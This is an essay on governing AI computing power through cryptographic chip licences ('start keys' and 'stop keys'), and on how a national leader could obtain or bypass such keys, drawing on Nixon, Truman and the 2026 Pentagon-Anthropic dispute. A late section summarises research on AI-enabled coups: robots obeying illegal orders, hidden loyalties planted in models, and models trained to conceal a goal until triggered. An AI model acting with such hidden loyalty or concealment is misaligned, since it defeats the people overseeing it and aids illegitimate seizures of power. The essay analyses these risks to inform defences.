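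| Approvals needed out of five | Leader gets a licence, independent keyholders | Leader gets a licence, 20% shared risk | Leader blocks someone else's licence, independent keyholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 47% | 58% | 3% |
| 3 | 16% | 33% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% | 83% |

These probabilities are illustrative, but the trade-off does not depend on the exact numbers. If all five signatures are required, a leader will find it very hard to get a licence from independent keyholders, but very easy to find one keyholder who will block someone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a scheme meant to spread power could give a great deal of it to everyone with a veto.

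Petrie and colleagues offer a partial solution, a set of baseline rules that they compare to a bill of rights. Even without a licence, chips could always run in small clusters or do work that the authorities had already certified as safe. A leader who blocked a licence could then limit an opponent's computing but not end it. The rules would have to be written very carefully, because if they contained a loophole, nobody could reliably make owners install a correction.

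### Start keys and stop keys

Someone must use a start key before the chips can begin work, whereas a stop key can only end work already under way. The difference matters most when the keyholder does nothing, because the chips then stay idle under a start key but keep running under a stop key.

A renewable chip licence, which Petrie calls a "deadman's switch", is a start key that the keyholder must use repeatedly to keep the chip running. A chip's owner could block a remote command to stop by disconnecting the chip from the network, but blocking messages does not help an owner who needs a new licence. Petrie and colleagues conclude that letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a chip from a distance. A single approval at the start of a training run gives the keyholder much less control, because there is nothing left to withhold once the run has begun.

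Politicians have mostly proposed stop keys. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the technical means to comply. Nothing would happen without an order from the department, so if the danger came from the president's own use of AI, the president could leave the power unused.

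A leader who wants to misuse AI generally needs active help from the holders of a start key, but needs the holders of a stop key only to delay or be absent. A high threshold therefore makes misuse harder with a start key and easier with a stop key. If four of five keyholders must approve a licence, the leader in the example above has a 3% chance of getting one. If four of five must agree to a shutdown, the leader has a 47% chance of avoiding it, because only two of them need to hold back.

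The drawback of a start key is that an accident can have the same effect as a refusal. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded against theft. Keyholders may also be out of reach, and as with the votes of missile crews, this is far more likely to block approval under a rule that requires all five than under one that requires three.

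*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the unresponsive keyholder among the unsolved problems. Designers could count silence as consent after a deadline, but then a key needed to start a computation would become one that could only stop it, and a leader could get his or her way by preventing the keyholders from responding. Designers could also let chips run slowly after their licences expire. In one scheme, a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance, which would nearly shut down a large training run but might keep a small service running. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider extending existing rules when the governments that approve them disagree.

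A licensing scheme can require more support for an AI agent to start work than to continue it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such a scheme, in which the people affected by an agent decide each period whether to renew its compute licence. The gap between the two levels of support keeps the agent from switching on and off with every small change of opinion. The scheme does not cover catastrophic or irreversible harms, and a separately certified safety limit overrides any amount of support.

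### Data centres on a host government's soil

A private company, often a foreign one, may own the data centre that a government wants to control. The host government can send in inspectors or police, and its law applies to the building. But the company's employees run the machines, and the company's home government may also claim authority over it. The host's actual control depends on whether the company cooperates and, if it doesn't, on whether the host can enforce its orders.

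Britain considered a stop key for this situation in 2026. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a proposed addition to a cybersecurity bill, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used in them, during an AI emergency. The government rejected the idea in September, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The objection has some force, because a minister could close a data centre in Britain, but the company might serve the same model to the same customers from another country.

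A government hosting a private data centre is also in a weaker position than Britain was with the Thor missiles, which had British crews. A data centre normally runs without the host government's employees, and its work continues unless the government intervenes. If the chip licence required the host government's signature, the company would need the government's approval at every renewal to continue the work.

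To get that power, the host would need the manufacturer to build the host's public key into the chips, and the countries where companies design and make the chips have more influence over that decision than the host does. An exporting government could insist on being the only authoriser, which would let it shut down data centres in another country without that country's consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will find this unacceptable, and describes the political objection to remote shutdown as more serious than the technical ones.

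Location checks could give an exporter similar power. In one version, a chip works normally only if it proves it is near a trusted computer by measuring how quickly the two exchange signals. Whoever runs the trusted computers can change where the chips can work, and might disable a particular chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest having chips accept answers from several countries' computers and hiding the identity of the chip that sends the signal.

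A host government would also need to know that the chips contained no hidden controls. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that has two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and locks if their outputs differ. They also suggest that each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want enclosures that its rival could not open. They advise against having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's computing.

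## How a head of government could obtain or bypass the key

A licensed chip can verify that its keyholders have signed, but not why they signed. A head of government who wanted a licence that the keyholders ought to refuse could replace them, order them to sign, or use chips that need no signature. The leader could also pressure the company that runs the data centre, or repurpose computing that the keyholders had already approved. American presidents have used similar methods against other kinds of checks.

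### Replacing the keyholders

In the Saturday Night Massacre of 20 October 1973, Richard Nixon had to ask only three people to find one who would dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who had subpoenaed his White House tapes. Elliot Richardson and William Ruckelshaus left office rather than do it, and Robert Bork dismissed Cox that evening.

A leader could dismiss each keyholder who refused to sign and ask the successor. Even if most refused, the leader would need to find only one who agreed. Requiring several signatures could mean more dismissals and a longer delay, but it wouldn't stop a leader who could keep replacing people.

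The refusals of 1973 still did Nixon great harm. He agreed to hand over the tapes within three days, and a new special prosecutor was appointed within two weeks. In November a federal judge ruled Cox's dismissal illegal, though Cox was not reinstated. Nixon resigned the following August. These consequences would have come too late to stop a missile launch, which would have been over in minutes, but a training run that takes months leaves time for a public resignation to have an effect.

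A leader can avoid a public refusal by choosing compliant people before asking them for anything. In February 2025 Donald Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the head of the Navy and moved to replace the services' top uniformed lawyers, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. No one had publicly refused an order beforehand. Replacing the lawyers also weakens the legal check on a nuclear order, because a commander who doubts that the order is legal will ask a military lawyer.

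Congress once tried to protect commissioners, including those of the Atomic Energy Commission, by allowing their removal only for causes such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects most similar commissions to lose it too, with the Federal Reserve as an exception.

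Congress can still write voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, which stops a commission from acting with too few members, or a supermajority, which usually requires a vote from the minority party. For a compute key, the safest rule would probably require a fixed number of votes from Senate-confirmed members, so that an empty seat counted as a refusal. A president could then dismiss the commissioners but could not get a licence until the Senate had approved replacements. The same rule would be harmful for a stop key, because a president could prevent a shutdown by dismissing the commissioners.

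Keyholders outside the executive branch would be harder for a president to replace, but American law makes them hard to appoint. Licensing private companies looks like executive work, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give such work to an officer it can remove. Judges have life tenure, and a special court has approved some national-security surveillance since 1978. But that court usually hears only the government's side, so a keyholding court modelled on it would be harder to dismiss than to mislead. A president could neither dismiss nor lawfully command a foreign government that held the key.

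### Ordering them to sign

Some laws already let a leader order the keyholders to hand over what they hold. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the president could direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces, and in 1951 Truman approved the transfer of bombs to Guam before he had spoken to the Commission's chairman. A law governing compute that had a similar clause for national defence would leave the keyholders no discretion over whether to comply.

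A leader could also use emergency powers. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border and used it to move military construction money to a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency over a president's veto.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets a president require companies to prioritise contracts for national defence. In February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, without the company's consent, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They also threatened to label Anthropic a security risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats "inherently contradictory", DW reported, since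 one treated the company's products as dangerous and the other as essential. The Pentagon did not invoke the act, so no court has decided whether it can force a company to drop restrictions on how customers use its models.

Courts can stop an unlawful seizure, but they need time. Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, and he returned the mills. That was quick for a court, but a leader could do a lot with a large computing cluster in eight weeks.

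A president's lawyers can quickly declare a licensing statute unconstitutional, and an official who accepts their opinion will stop enforcing it. Even then, chips that require a valid cryptographic signature will not run without one. That protection disappears if the people who have the signing keys work for the president, since they can obey an order to sign.

### Building computing power without a key

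A government could exempt its own chips. The European Union's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American law would probably include a similar exemption. The leader would then need money, chips and a site. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips at one of its laboratories. That machine is meant for science, but the announcement shows that a government can buy this much computing power.

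A government could also get around the licence mechanism by collecting older chips made without it. Even if every new chip had the mechanism, the chips already in use would take years to wear out or become obsolete. Or it could order a manufacturer to leave the mechanism out.

A large site is hard to hide, but the people who notice it may not be able to act. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in defence spending, asked about one of the project's plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did.

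Blocking this route would require a law with no exemption for the government, inspectors who could enter classified sites, and cooperation from the few foreign companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Forethought recommends spreading AI development and the chip supply chain across several countries, and mentions the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions among them. Spreading the supply chain seems the better protection, because Britain's veto under that agreement had no physical control behind it and lapsed in less than five years.

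Forethought also advises against a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary. Competing companies can examine one another's systems and have a commercial reason to sell access to their own. With a central project, fewer outsiders could check the work, and presidential appointees would control the best systems.

### Pressing the company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented attempt by a government to get wider use of an AI system from its supplier. The dispute was over contract terms and involved no compute key, but it shows what happens when a private company refuses a president.

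*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

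On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He allowed up to six months for the change and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

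The rest of the government obeyed almost at once. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, "[p]er POTUS", and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off access within days. Within hours of the break, OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic replied that no amount of intimidation would change its position, and it sued in two courts under two different laws. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition so that troops in combat would not lose them.

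The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no real reason to expect sabotage. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after declaring Anthropic a risk, and on 4 March one of its under secretaries wrote, "we are very close here". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend a parallel designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's need for AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case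 Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

Anthropic held out longer than any commissioner of the 1940s could have, because a president cannot dismiss a private company's chief executive. The company says the resulting designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Its refusal did not keep the Pentagon from finding another supplier. Forethought argued in 2025 that terms of service were a promising protection because governments cannot change them unilaterally. That is true of any one contract, but a leader who can choose among several suppliers needs only one of them to agree. Restrictions would work better if a statute imposed them on every supplier, or if the chips themselves enforced them.

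A government may find it easier to pressure the owner of a data centre than the developer of a model, because the owner cannot move its buildings abroad and needs permits and grid connections that officials can delay. An owner threatened with such delays could still refuse to run a particular job, but its shareholders would have good reason to want a settlement.

### Using what the keyholders have already approved

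Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and once the military had a model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon could in principle have used it for a prohibited purpose without Anthropic's knowledge.

A leader could do much the same under a compute key. If a company had licences to train a general-purpose model and to serve its customers, the leader could take a copy of the finished model and give it different work on the same approved chips. The keyholders would have approved all of the computation, but not the leader's use of it.

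The approved capacity could be very large. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human worker, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. That assumption may be very wrong, but a data centre built for millions of customers would be useful to a leader even if the true number were a thousandth of the estimate.

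Short licences would limit the damage, because keyholders who discovered the misuse could refuse to renew them. The operator would need to give the keyholders records of what the chips were doing so that they could discover it. The model would also have to be unable to run on unlicensed chips, which is difficult to ensure once a copy has left the building.

### Doing without people

A nuclear launch still requires officers to answer the president's call, send the message and turn the keys. Schlesinger's 1974 instruction depended on their willingness to telephone him first. If enough of them refuse to obey, the president cannot launch, whatever the rules are.

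"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this last check. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can strike, leak or refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. In one scenario in the report, military robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, and some of them obey an illegal order when the two conflict.

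They do not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. But a commander in chief has a legitimate reason to ask for obedience, and it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order that a senior officer says is legal. Governments at war may not wait to solve that problem. The leader also would not need to automate the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other units from intervening.

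A second danger is secret loyalty. Someone who controls an AI company could have its systems build hidden obedience into the next generation, which could then pass it on to systems the government buys. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears, though the deception was still basic. A third is exclusive access, where a few officials have far better tools for hacking, planning and persuasion than anyone who might oppose them. They could use those tools against the key by breaking into the signing system or finding a gap in the law.

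The argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and on governments using it in place of people. Neither has fully happened. Automation could also make seizing power harder, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and every copy would have that training. Missile crews with the same training might have the same doubts, but copies of one model are far more alike. Either nearly all of them would refuse a given order or nearly all would obey it, so whoever decides how to train them has great influence over the outcome.

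A compute key would be most useful before a leader has a loyal AI workforce, since building one takes a great deal of computing power. The people who guard the signing keys, run the data centre and enforce the law can resist a leader only while the leader needs them. Once that workforce exists, the leader might still need signatures, but would have much less to fear from the people who withheld them.

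### How computing power differs from warheads

Training a leading AI model takes months, while a president might have ten minutes or less to answer a missile attack. The pace of training therefore doesn't require one person to decide alone. If the keyholders took two days to answer a request for a hundred-day training run, they would delay it by 2%. They could read the developer's plans, consult experts and ask for changes.

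A mistaken approval of a training run is also easier to correct than a mistaken missile launch, because nobody can recall a missile. Keyholders who approved a run in March can refuse to renew its licence in April, or at any later renewal, and evidence of misuse may appear between decisions.

In ordinary times, nuclear crews receive no launch orders, but AI chips run all day for hospitals, banks and government offices. Keyholders who have to renew thousands of licences a week will probably renew most of them without much thought, or let software do it. Even without a leader's demand, the pressure to sign would be strong, because refusing would interrupt services that people rely on.

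The greatest disadvantage of applying custody to AI is that trained models can be copied. A stolen warhead can be used only once, but a copied model can run in many places at once while the original stays where it was. Civilian custody could work in 1949 partly because the United States had 169 bombs and knew where they were. A government can similarly count AI chips, but it cannot be sure how many copies of a model exist. A key that controls training therefore protects much better against future models than against those already trained.

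A private company can refuse, publish its reasons and sue, whereas the Commission's custodians were public servants and the soldiers around them were under the president's command. But a company can also be the danger. Forethought considers the heads of AI projects, who are unelected, as likely to attempt a coup as heads of state or military officials. If the owner of a data centre were also its only keyholder, the key would not reduce that risk.

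### The case against spreading the key

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The serious objection behind this rhetoric is that an elected government must be able to defend the country without asking permission from people nobody elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether an operation will work. A Pentagon official recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to their restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond those restrictions, but requiring such calls during a battle would be impractical.

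Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. He also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model. A compute key, however, would create the power that worried Katsas, because it is designed to let someone outside stop the chips.

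One answer to this always/never dilemma is to apply the strictest approvals to training and give defensive systems already in use long licences that nobody can revoke early. An air-defence network or a team repairing damage from a cyberattack would never have to wait for a signature. But a leader could describe almost any use as defensive, and every exemption adds to the computing power available without the keyholders' agreement.

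The other objection is that the key could make a leader stronger. A government that can approve computing could also refuse it to a critical newspaper, an opposition party or a company that had offended the president. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would already make it easier to enforce laws selectively against political opponents. The key would also let the leader decide which opponents had their own AI.

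The events of February 2026 suggest how this might work. To punish Anthropic, the administration had to cancel contracts, threaten other companies and defend itself in two courts, and Anthropic kept operating. If the president had controlled the licences for Anthropic's chips, he could have let them expire. If the licences had lasted six days, the company would have lost all its computing power within a week, almost six months before Lin ruled in its favour.
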